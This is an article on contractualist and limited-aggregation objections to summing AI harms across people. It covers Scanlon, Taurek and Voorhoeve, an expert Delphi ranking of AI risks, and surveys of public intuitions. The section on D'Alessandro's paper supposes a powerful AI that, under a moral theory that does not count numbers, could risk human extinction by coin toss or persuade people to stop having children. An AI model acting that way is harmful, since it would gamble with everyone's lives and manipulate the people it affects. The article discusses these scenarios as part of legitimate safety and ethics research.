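# Contractualist and anti-aggregation objections to summing AI harms across people

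## What it means to add up AI harms across people

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up different people's harms or benefits and using the total to decide what to do. Most rankings of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) aggregate in some form. They rank a harm higher the more people it affects, so a small loss to very many people can outrank a death. Some philosophers reject this. Contractualists, of whom T. M. Scanlon is the best known, have usually held that one person's harm should be compared with other people's harms one at a time, never with a group total. Other critics would allow adding, but only among harms of similar severity. The rule that a regulator or funder adopts affects how much attention goes to human extinction, small harms to millions of people, and severe harms to a few.

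### The Transmitter Room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon gave the standard case against adding up harms across people. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him agonising electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. The match has an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon concludes that they should free him at once, however large the audience.

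Adding up the harms gives a different answer once enough people are watching. Suppose one viewer's missed fifteen minutes weigh a millionth as much as Jones's hour of shocks. The losses of a million viewers then equal his harm, and those of 500 million outweigh it five hundred to one. If each viewer's loss weighs less, more viewers are needed, but as long as the weight is above zero, adding favors keeping the transmitter on for a large enough audience.

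Philosophers describe such cases in terms of claims, or complaints. A person's claim is their reason to favor or oppose an option because of how it affects them. Its strength is how much they stand to gain or lose, which some views also discount by probability. Jones has a very strong claim to immediate rescue, and each viewer has a very weak claim against it. Philosophers disagree about whether the viewers' weak claims can together outweigh Jones's.

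The main argument against adding up harms across people is the separateness of persons, which the political philosopher John Rawls raised against utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being). Adding harms makes sense within a single life. A patient may sensibly accept a hundred small pains to avoid one large one, because the same patient feels all of them. But nobody feels the combined frustration of 500 million football fans. Only an imaginary spectator who experienced everyone's pleasures and pains as his own would suffer that total, and Rawls thought utilitarians were in effect deciding from that spectator's point of view.

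Contractualism turns the same thought into a test of wrongness, by which an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, small complaints from different people cannot be added together because each person may object only on their own behalf, not on behalf of a group. A contractualist of this kind therefore compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and Jones's is always stronger.

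Not everyone shares the verdict. Bertram (2006) quoted the case in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post written during that year's tournament, and judged that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. The post is a few lines long and seems half-joking, so it is weak evidence of what people in general think, but it is a fair reminder that the case rests on an intuition.

Scanlon has changed his mind about part of the argument, and in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) he calls it a mistake to have barred aggregation altogether. Adding has an obvious appeal when the harms are equal. If a lifeguard can reach either five drowning swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another, nearly everyone thinks the lifeguard should go to the five. A principle that let the lifeguard pick the single swimmer, he argues, would not take everyone's reasons into account.

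Scanlon still sides with Jones, but for a different reason. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and may have taken their money for it. Because of that assurance, it should schedule routine maintenance for an hour when few people are watching. But relieving Jones's pain is clearly reason enough to break the assurance, and once it lapses, the company has no remaining obligations to viewers that could be added together. Scanlon thinks the same holds for the enjoyment of strangers who were promised nothing. He admits that he has no general account of when a reason is relevant to a decision, so his view leaves much unsettled for anyone who has to rank harms that are more evenly matched.

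### How an AI risk ranking adds up harm

People who rank AI risks seldom discuss aggregation, but they usually measure harm by totals. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm. The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), starts from that advice. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

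The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ran from 34 to 163. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. The scale defines every level in ten areas of harm. Four of the areas show how it works:

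| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
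| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Data of more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

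The remaining six areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, and human and civil rights.

On this scale, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies add no new AI-specific safeguards. If they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, five risks stay above 10% and all 24 stay at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues caution that risk specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers. They also did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes happens, and nobody can calculate it from the separate figures because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

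The privacy column shows most clearly how harms to different people add up. A leak that exposes the same identifiable data about each victim counts as a minor harm with 1,000 victims, a substantial one with a million, and a severe one with two million, though no individual victim is worse off in the largest leak than in the smallest. The Delphi scale thus folds the spread of harm into its severity. The scale draws on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, but CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* lists severity and spread as two separate factors for later versions to cover.

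Money works the same way. Taking $12.50 from each of 8 billion people adds up to a loss of $100 billion, which, by the dollar figure alone, reaches the same level as killing a million people. An expert might hesitate to rate it that high, because the wording beside the figure is "economic collapse", and a loss of $12.50 per person would not collapse the economy. But the scale sets no minimum for what any single person must lose, and at least one expert added up losses in this way. Commenting on AI systems that work less well for some groups, this expert argued that poor performance leads firms to make poor decisions, and that the cost, "aggregated across the global economy", could easily pass $100 million, the threshold for severe harm.

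The first draft set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss even lower, at $10 billion, or $1.25 per person. After experts who piloted the survey objected, the team raised it tenfold, partly because some risks were already estimated to cause more than $10 billion in damage a year (the study cites work on cybercrime). Under the old threshold, an ordinary year's losses from those risks would have counted as catastrophic. The change left a gap between severe and catastrophic, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither category.

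Dividing the dollar thresholds by the death thresholds gives an implied dollar value per death, which varies widely. It is $1 million per casualty at the bottom of the substantial level, $10,000 per death at the top of the severe level, and $100,000 per death at the bottom of the catastrophic level. It would be unfair to read these figures as valuations that anyone defended. Saeri and colleagues concede that the measures may not be equivalent within a level, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They accepted the imprecision in order to have a single scale for 24 very different risks.

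The study adds up each type of harm across people, but it doesn't add the types together. MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that led the work, told experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk that is severe for both privacy and democracy is therefore still rated only severe.

The unit being rated also matters. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a similar five-level scale but rates single incidents, so it misses diffuse harms, such as lost jobs, that build up over many events. A ranking made that way would place small, widespread harms lower than the Delphi study does, even though its makers had taken no position against aggregation.

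### What the severity score averages

The study ranks its 24 risks by expected severity, which is an average of the five levels weighted by their probabilities. If *p*₁ is the probability of negligible harm, *p*₂ of minor harm and so on, then

expected severity = 1·*p*₁ + 2·*p*₂ + 3·*p*₃ + 4·*p*₄ + 5·*p*₅.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, uses the example of a hypothetical risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. The score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

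The level numbers rise in equal steps even though the harms grow much faster. Each level of financial loss starts at about a hundred times the one below, except the last, which starts at a thousand times. If we replace the level numbers in the worked example with the smallest dollar loss at each level, the expected loss is about $5.015 billion. The 5% chance of catastrophe accounts for $5 billion of that, or more than 99%. In the score of 2.55, the same chance accounts for 0.25 points, a little under a tenth.

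This compression can hide very large differences. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. The first means at most 99 casualties, while the second means at least 500,000 expected deaths. Moving one percentage point of probability from negligible to catastrophic adds 0.04 to the score and at least 10,000 expected deaths. Moving four points from negligible to minor also adds 0.04 to the score but no expected deaths.

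Something like this seems to have happened at the top of the actual ranking. The five highest risks all have mean severities between 3.44 and 3.49, so they look tied. But their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8%, for false or misleading information, to 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If the catastrophe were a million deaths, the smallest number that qualifies, that gap of 8.7 percentage points would equal 87,000 expected deaths. The mean severities barely reflect this gap, though the real gap could be much smaller, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly.

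The study's score is therefore a poor guide to what we should do if we add up harm, because it takes totals across people and compresses them into levels. Anyone who accepts full aggregation, the view that harms of any size may always be added across people, has reason to count harm in lives, hours or dollars instead.

### Four harms and one regulator

A simpler, invented case makes that count easy to follow. Suppose an AI regulator has the means to prevent only one of four harms:

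1. **The lost hour.** 100 million people each lose an hour, say because an automated customer-service system sends them in circles.
2. **The ten named people.** Ten people, whose names the regulator knows, will die because of a faulty AI system in the hospital that is treating them.
3. **The scattered risk.** 100 million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death from an AI product, independently of one another.
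4. **The extinction risk.** There is a one-in-10,000 chance that an AI system kills all 8 billion people alive.

To add these up, the regulator needs a common unit. Suppose each death takes away 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours, and an hour lost to the customer-service system counts the same as an hour lost to an early death. For each of the two risks, the regulator multiplies the number of deaths by their probability to get expected deaths.

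| Harm | Calculation | Hours of life | Deaths or equivalent | Rank by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extinction risk | 8 billion × 1/10,000 | 280 billion | 800,000 | 1st |
| The lost hour | 100 million ÷ 350,000 | 100 million | about 285 | 2nd |
| The scattered risk | 100 million × 1/1,000,000 | 35 million | 100 | 3rd |
| The ten named people | 10 × 1 | 3.5 million | 10 | 4th |

The extinction risk comes first, with a total nearly 3,000 times that of the lost hour. It would still come first at a probability of one in ten million, which gives 800 expected deaths. The total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, though many people who worry about extinction would want to include them.

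The ten named people come last, and this ranking does not depend on the exact numbers stipulated. For the lost hour to fall below ten deaths, a single death would have to take away more than 1,100 years of life. Equivalently, the customer-service system would need to waste only a little over two minutes of each person's time for fixing it to outweigh saving the ten. The lost hour's place above the scattered risk is less secure. It holds for any realistic length of a life, but it depends on how much an hour is worth. If an hour on hold is only a tenth as bad as an hour cut from the end of a life, the lost hour drops to about 28 deaths, which is below the scattered risk but still well above the ten.

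A sum like this also leaves out a lot of information. With the scattered risk, about 100 of the 100 million people will almost certainly die, though nobody can tell beforehand which ones. The extinction risk is correlated, so it kills everyone or no one, and in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 nobody dies. The table lists both only as expected deaths, and critics of aggregation disagree about whether a risk of death should count as a harm in advance or only when somebody dies of it. The sum also omits how the harm is distributed. Each of the ten people stands to lose 350,000 hours for certain, while none of the 100 million people whose combined loss ranks above theirs in the second row stands to lose more than one hour.

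## Ranking harms by the strongest individual complaint

No aggregation is the view that harms to different people never add up. Someone who holds it still needs a way to choose between options when people's interests conflict. The usual procedure is to list each person's complaint against each option, compare the complaints in pairs, and choose the option against which the strongest complaint is weakest.

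As a formula, let *v*ᵢ(*a*) stand for how well person *i* does under option *a*, measured in hours of life, say. The person's complaint against *a* is how far it falls short of the best that any available option *b* would give them:

*c*ᵢ(*a*) = max over *b* of *v*ᵢ(*b*) − *v*ᵢ(*a*)

The rule is to choose the option *a* that gives the smallest value of

max over *i* of *c*ᵢ(*a*).

This is a minimax rule, meaning that it minimises a maximum. The number of people who share a complaint appears nowhere in it.

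Suppose the AI regulator can prevent either the lost hour or the deaths of the ten named patients. If it prevents the lost hour, ten people each have a complaint of 350,000 hours. If it saves the patients, 100 million people each have a complaint of one hour. Adding up the hours favored preventing the lost hour, but the minimax rule favors saving the patients, because 350,000 hours is more than one hour. The minimax rule would give the same answer if all 8 billion people stood to lose the hour and only one patient were dying.

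### Why Scanlon counts only individuals' reasons

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon reached this kind of rule by limiting the reasons that can count against a moral principle to the personal reasons of single individuals, which concern their own well-being, interests or status. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that this restriction blocks adding in two places. Nobody may cite a group's total loss as part of their own complaint, and nobody may combine several people's complaints into a larger one. The restriction also excludes what Scanlon calls impersonal values. As Munoz-Dardé explains, natural beauty and cultural goods can count only through what they mean for particular people.

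Scanlon adopted the restriction because he thinks we should be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. If the regulator lets a patient die to spare everyone else an hour, it owes that patient an explanation, and it cannot name anyone who would otherwise have suffered more. He also thought the restriction made contractualism a clear alternative to utilitarianism. Without it, a utilitarian could offer the group's total loss as a reason to reject any principle that failed to maximise well-being.

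A minimax formula that measures complaints in lost hours of life simplifies Scanlon's view, because personal reasons for rejecting a principle also include being treated unfairly or with disrespect. His argument for saving the greater number relies on a complaint about unfairness.

### Taurek's more radical view

The minimax rule ignores how many people have a complaint but still compares the sizes of complaints. John Taurek went further in his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?". Suppose Alan needs a whole supply of medicine to survive, while Bob and Christine need only half of it each. Taurek thought a stranger holding the medicine could permissibly save either Alan or the other two. He appealed to the separateness of persons, arguing that mild headaches in any number of different people never add up to a migraine for anyone.

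Taurek allowed rescuers to save either group without tossing a coin, as Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One*. Taurek wrote that he would flip a coin if equal concern were his only motive, and philosophers often misreport this as a requirement. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, describes the view that way, on the grounds that equal concern demands giving everyone the same chance of survival, as a fair coin does. In Taurek's view, rescuers must still save someone if they can do so with little sacrifice, and they may not save Bob alone when there is enough medicine for Christine too.

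Taurek's reasoning also threatens comparisons between two single people. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, showed this with a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Taurek held that the second stranger could permissibly choose to save his own arm, and that our duty must be the same as his. Together these claims imply that we have no duty to save the life rather than the arm. The minimax rule, which minimizes the strongest individual complaint, does give us that duty, because losing a life is the stronger complaint. One can therefore reject aggregation without accepting Taurek's view.

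### A million broken legs

The minimax rule has its own problem when many people face a harm only somewhat smaller than the worst one. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a choice between saving a million people from each breaking their left leg and saving one person from breaking both legs. Someone facing two broken legs has a stronger complaint than someone facing one, so under the rule we must help the one person, even if everybody else on Earth were about to break a leg. This is very hard to accept, and unlike in the case of the lost hour, nobody can defend it by calling the smaller harm trivial.

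The blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) discusses a further objection from Parfit. Suppose we can give one person in a community of a million an extra half a million minutes of life, or give each of the others one extra minute. The rule favors the one person, who has the stronger complaint. But if the same choice comes up once for each person and we follow the rule every time, everyone gains half a million minutes instead of about a million, which is roughly a year less.

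A contractualist can reply that contractualism applies to principles rather than single acts. Under a principle of always favoring the one person, everybody would lose a year over the whole series, so the principle fails even under the minimax rule. But this reply works only where everyone gets an equal share of turns, so it gives no reason to spare a million left legs if the choice arises only once.

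### Scanlon's tie-breaker

Equal harms cause a different problem. With medicine for either Alan or both Bob and Christine, the strongest complaint on each side is one death, and the formula gives a tie. Most people think we must save the two. Scanlon tried to reach that answer without adding, using an argument that the philosopher Frances Kamm had also developed. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, sets it out through three cases:

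1. Only Alan needs the medicine. We must save him.
2. Bob needs it too, and there is enough for only one of them. We may now save either, so Bob's presence has changed what we must do.
3. Christine needs it as well, and the supply would save both her and Bob. If we may still save either side, her presence seems to have changed nothing.

Christine can object that such a principle gives her life no weight, although Alan's and Bob's lives each made a difference. She makes this complaint on her own behalf, so it satisfies the restriction to individuals' reasons. Scanlon concluded that her claim must break the tie.

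A weighted lottery that gave Bob and Christine's side a two-in-three chance of being saved would also let Christine's presence make a difference. Scanlon answered that once we have given weight to saving each person, our reasons already favor the pair, so no lottery is needed. Zhang isn't persuaded, because the lottery meets Christine's complaint if it is only that her presence should matter.

Otsuka objects that the tie-breaker does add claims together. Alan's claim ties with Bob's and with Christine's when it is compared with each separately. Christine's claim breaks the tie only when it is considered alongside Bob's, so it takes both claims together to defeat Alan's. Kamm took up this criticism in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005), which examines what balancing and tie-breaking involve.

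Doggett disputes the charge of unfairness by arguing that even on Taurek's view, Christine's presence makes a difference, since we may now save her and must do so if we save Bob. Muñoz explains the dispute with two ideas from voting theory. A voting rule is anonymous if swapping who holds which preference never changes the result, and responsive if a single voter's change of mind can break a tie. Majority rule has both properties, while unanimity rule, which gives everyone a veto, is anonymous but not responsive. Unanimity rule still treats voters as equals, so equality alone doesn't guarantee the responsiveness that Scanlon's argument requires.

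This undermines the claim that we can justify saving Bob and Christine without any aggregation, though it doesn't make saving them wrong. Scanlon has since given up the complete ban on aggregation. Even a successful tie-breaker wouldn't help with the million broken legs, because one broken leg doesn't tie with two, so the other 999,999 people have no tie to break. Zhang raises the same difficulty for a choice between preventing one death and preventing many cases of paraplegia. We could let several lesser harms combine to create a tie, but then we would need a reason why headaches can't combine too.

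### Comparing options two at a time

A further problem arises when there are more than two options. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines a rescuer with three pills and four people who have lost the use of all their limbs. Each of the first three would regain the use of both arms from one pill and gain nothing from extra pills. The fourth would regain the use of one limb per pill.

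| Option | First three people | Fourth person | Limbs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three regain two limbs each | None | 6 |
| 2 | Two regain two limbs each, one regains none | One limb | 5 |
| 3 | One regains two limbs, two regain none | Two limbs | 4 |
| 4 | None regains any | Three limbs | 3 |

Each step down the table takes two limbs from one person to give the fourth person one more, so pairwise comparison ranks option 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 4. But it also ranks option 4 above option 1, because the fourth person's three limbs outweigh any other single person's two. Whichever option the rescuer chooses, another ranks higher.

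The minimax formula avoids this cycle by measuring each complaint against the best of all the available options. The strongest complaint against option 1 is three limbs, and the strongest against each of the others is two, so the formula rejects option 1 and the rest tie. This is odd because option 1 restores the most limbs. The result also depends on which options are available, since the formula would choose option 1 if the only alternative were option 2.

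Otsuka admits that people with ordinary views about aggregation can fall into cycles too. But those cycles need a long chain of very small differences, and people may be misjudging the small steps. The pill case has only four options, with large differences between them.

### A survey about compromise

So far the evidence against each rule has been philosophers' intuitions about invented cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked members of the public to choose between adding and an alternative they call contractualist. Their alternative is not Scanlon's. It is the Nash Product, a formula from bargaining theory that multiplies what each group gains and picks the proposal with the largest product. In one of their scenarios, three groups of 33 people would save different amounts on a medical visit. The last column adds the minimax rule for comparison:

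| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 | $100 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 | $50 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 | $50 |

Adding favors the second proposal, and the Nash Product favors the third. The minimax rule ranks the two equally because someone gives up $50 under either one.

The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who had passed a test on reading charts. They picked the "best compromise" in scenarios about waiting times, travel times, years of life and costs. There were 102 participants in each of four conditions, which differed in the charts shown. Each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios where the sum and the Nash Product favored different options. With an area chart, 165 answers matched the Nash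 Product's option and 26 matched the sum's; with a volume chart, the counts were 145 and 38; with both charts, 158 and 24; and with neither, 116 and 37. Random guessing would give each option about 72.

The area chart was meant to make the sum easy to see, so the charts don't fully explain the preference for the Nash Product. People did find the bare numbers hard. When both formulas agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 answers given without a chart chose it. The study also tested language models of the time, and GPT-4 never chose the proposal with the highest sum when the two formulas disagreed.

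This is good evidence that people dislike very unequal compromises, but it isn't evidence against aggregation. As Moore and colleagues note, maximising the product is the same as adding up the logarithms of the gains, so enough small gains can still outweigh one person's large loss. If one person's benefit fell from 101 to 1, a plain sum would still increase if at least 101 other people each gained one unit. If those others were rising from 50 to 51, the Nash Product would increase if there were at least 234 of them. Every group in the scenarios was also the same size, so participants never had to decide whether a larger group should count for more.

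The study did test one rule that comes closer to not aggregating, which is to pick whatever is best for the worst-off group. Participants strongly preferred the Nash Product to this rule. Moore and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which people preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst-off.

Other AI researchers use "contractualist" in a similarly broad sense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends contractualist methods for deciding how AI systems should behave, meaning that the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards. This does not settle whether the standards would add up harms across people.

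### Giving the rule to an AI

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) asks what a powerful AI system would do if it followed a morality that does not count numbers. He considers four policies for choosing between saving a few people and saving many. The AI could save the many out of regard for each extra person, toss a coin weighted by the size of each group, toss a fair coin, or save whomever it liked.

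The first policy is less safe than it sounds because it gives no guidance on weighing lives against other things. An AI could value every human life equally and still put more value on a goal that required everyone's death. D'Alessandro calculates that an AI using a weighted coin to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population would have a one-in-three chance of choosing extinction. With a fair coin, the chance would be one in two. He thinks this happens because non-aggregative theories cannot treat extinction as uniquely bad. People who found that their moral theory permitted such a disaster would probably start to doubt the theory, and he thinks we can't rely on an AI to do the same.

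The coin-flip example is weaker than it looks because extinction would also kill everyone who dies in the smaller catastrophe. Nobody has a reason to prefer extinction, and half the world has a very strong reason against it. Otsuka's skeptic about numbers accepts a duty to save more people when doing so makes nobody worse off, and Muñoz finds the same duty in Taurek. The minimax rule also favors preventing extinction, so there is no need to flip a coin.

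D'Alessandro's diagnosis holds up better than his example. The danger is real when the two groups don't overlap. If an AI had to let either five billion people die or the other three billion, a coin weighted by group size would leave a three-in-eight chance that the five billion die. The minimax rule can even favor extinction if the alternative is worse than death for one person. Suppose humanity could survive only if one man endured decades of torture, and that escaping the torture by dying mattered more to him than 40 more years of life would to anyone else. His complaint would then be the strongest, and the rule would let all 8 billion people die.

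His target here is Taurek's kind of view. He discusses contractualism separately, and one of his worries there is a very persuasive AI whose morality permits convincing people to stop having children. Limited aggregation adds up harms only when they are serious enough compared with the gravest competing harm. He concedes that this view is not indifferent between one death and extinction, because it lets deaths add up. He thinks the safety of an AI that followed it would depend on the rest of the AI's morality, since limited aggregation is only part of a moral theory and philosophers combine it with principles that he considers risky on other grounds.

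## Letting only comparable harms add up

Supporters of limited aggregation want to free Jones however large the audience, but also to help a million people with one broken leg each rather than one person with two. Scanlon allowed for both judgments in 1998 when he wrote that numbers matter if the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one, and Kamm defended a similar idea. Alex Voorhoeve turned it into a definite rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), and most of the later debate is about that rule.

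### Working through the rule

The rule has five steps:

1. Measure each person's claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
2. For each claim, find the strongest claim that competes with it. Two claims compete if nobody can satisfy both.
3. Discard every claim that is too weak beside its strongest competitor. The claims that remain are the relevant ones.
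4. Add up the relevant claims on each side, weighting each by its strength.
5. Choose the side with the larger total.

Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of one person's claim, *s*ₘₐₓ the strength of the strongest claim competing with it, and *r* the threshold. The claim counts only if

*s*ᵢ ≥ *r* × *s*ₘₐₓ.

Setting *r* to 0 gives full aggregation, while at 1 a claim counts only if no stronger claim competes with it, so numbers matter only between equal harms. Voorhoeve doesn't name a fraction, and the threshold need not be a constant fraction, but an invented value of one-fiftieth allows a definite calculation.

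Suppose the AI regulator is dealing with harms of three sizes. A death takes away 350,000 hours of life, as before. A false facial-recognition match sends someone to prison for ten years, which is equivalent to losing about 87,500 hours if a year in prison is as bad as a year lost. An automated phone system annoys each caller for one hour. For simplicity, the figures leave out the extra weight for people who are worse off.

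| Option A prevents | Option B prevents | Relevant total, A | Relevant total, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | Three imprisonments | 350,000 | 262,500 | A |
| One death | Five imprisonments | 350,000 | 437,500 | B |
| One death | An hour's annoyance for 100 million people | 350,000 | 0 | A |
| One death | Three imprisonments, and an hour's annoyance for 100 million people | 350,000 | 262,500 | A |

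The last row shows what the discarding step does. A plain sum would give option B more than 100 million hours, nearly 300 times the total for option A. Under the rule, those hours are discarded, so they can't close even the small gap left by the three imprisonments. For the same reason, the regulator should save the ten named patients rather than prevent the lost hour, however many people would lose it.

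Small harms still count when nothing much larger is at stake. Suppose the regulator must choose between preventing an hour's annoyance for 100 million people and preventing a whole wasted day for three million. An hour is one twenty-fourth of a day, which is enough to pass the threshold, so the regulator adds up both sides. It prevents the annoyance, which totals 100 million hours against 72 million for the wasted days.

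### Where the threshold comes from

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who writes about health policy, has asked supporters of such rules to explain why adding suits some cases and comparing people one by one suits others. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases an answer on how far people may favor themselves. It seems morally permissible for each of us to care somewhat more about our own life than about a stranger's. So we should imagine having the smaller claim, with as much concern for ourselves as is morally permitted and as little for strangers as is required. The smaller claim is relevant if we would then put it ahead of a stranger's larger claim in a choice between the two.

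Voorhoeve imagines a man who can spend his own money either on preventing his paraplegia or on curing a stranger's terminal illness. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but he may choose to save himself, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

The sacrifice test, which Curran (2025) uses in *Longtermism and aggregation*, puts the question more directly. Could a person permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm in order to spare a stranger the larger one? If so, the smaller harm is relevant to the larger. Most people would think it permissible to refuse ten years in prison to save a stranger's life, and wrong to refuse an hour on the phone. (The test is harder to apply when the smaller harm is only a tiny risk of something terrible.)

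Supporters disagree about intermediate harms. Kamm thinks that paraplegia is not always serious enough to be relevant to death, though quadriplegia is. Many writers assume that losing a finger is too minor to be relevant, but it isn't obvious that people must give up a finger to save a stranger's life. A regulator would have to settle such cases one at a time, and the answers could change which risks it acts on.

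John Halstead has raised two objections to Voorhoeve's account. One is that the threshold seems contrived to produce the desired verdicts. Voorhoeve accepts that the verdicts are part of the evidence for the threshold. Moral philosophers usually work this way, testing principles and judgments about cases against each other, and the threshold also has an independent basis in what people may do for themselves.

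Halstead's other objection is that the test compares people one at a time, which makes sense only if we already reject adding. Voorhoeve replies that he isn't trying to prove that comparing people one at a time is right. He takes it to be half of morality, with adding as the other half, and uses the test to find out when ignoring the strongest claim would be an especially serious failure. This reply is fair, but it means the test gives a committed full aggregationist no reason to change their mind.

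### Whether people think this way

If the case for the rule rests partly on common verdicts, surveys can help test it. In 2015 Korbinian Rüger, then a student at the London School of Economics, asked 532 people whether any number of cases of paraplegia, or of day-long mild headaches, could outweigh one young adult's death. Voorhoeve reports that 63.9% said enough cases of paraplegia could but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% said that neither could, and only 4.1% gave the fully aggregative answer that both could. But most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and people already interested in aggregation were probably more likely to reply.

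Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) ran a better survey, with members of the British public. Respondents first rated the severity of a mild nail disease, paraplegia and a fatal autoimmune disorder, and the analysis included only the 389 who ranked them in that order, from least to most severe. Each respondent then advised a health director who could fund only one of two programmes, each of which would cure 100 people of a different condition. Those who chose the programme for the fatal disorder then said how many people the other would have to cure for the two to be equally good, or answered that no number would be enough.

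| Pattern of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Enough paraplegia can outweigh the deaths, but no amount of nail disease can (limited aggregation) | 33% |
| Enough of either can (full aggregation) | 12% |
| No amount of either can | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

The result counts against full aggregation and only moderately supports limited aggregation. Limited aggregation was the most common of the three consistent patterns, but two-thirds of respondents did not follow it. Its share falls to 25%, and full aggregation's to 10%, if we leave out people who gave the two programmes equal priority because they thought paraplegia nearly as bad as the fatal disorder.

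Most of the 44% gave equal priority to curing 100 people of a worse condition and 100 people of a milder one, which all three views forbid. Some may have been unwilling to choose. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that about a quarter of all respondents could instead be following a view like Taurek's, on which a rescuer may side with anyone who could permissibly save themselves. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether people who reject small harms do so because the harms are small compared with a death or small in themselves.

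Luptakova and Voorhoeve also review earlier studies, which found the same shift as the smaller harm gets milder. In 1996, Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many people would have to be cured of a lesser illness to match the benefit of saving ten lives. When the illness was a harmless cyst, 40.5% said that no number would do, against 4.8% when it was a benign brain tumour that caused debilitating headaches. In a 2007 study of more than 800 Americans by Damschroder and colleagues, 40% would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, but only 7% would when the alternative was curing up to a million people of paraplegia. These studies also have weaknesses. Ubel's sample was very small, and its question was about benefit rather than what one should do.

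Hausman instead points out that public health systems treat minor ailments with money that could save lives, and that few people object. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes turn into serious ones, and that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that covers them, in which case treating a cold takes nothing from a dying patient. The two did compete in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, by cost-effectiveness. The list put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and there was a public outcry. Hausman attributes the outcry to compassion for the dying, while Voorhoeve thinks this compassion is part of what the rule expresses. The case shows that people may reject a ranking by totals when they see what it contains, though it can't show which alternative they would prefer.

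### Cycles and the problem of a single list

Limited aggregation can produce cyclic rankings. Francis, who accepts the view, grants this. To see how it happens, we can add another harm to the regulator's three. A warehouse robot severs a worker's finger, which counts for 3,500 hours. That is a hundredth of a death, so it is too small to count against one, but it is a twenty-fifth of a ten-year prison term and does count against that. The rule then gives these verdicts:

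- Preventing five imprisonments beats preventing one death, by 437,500 hours to 350,000.
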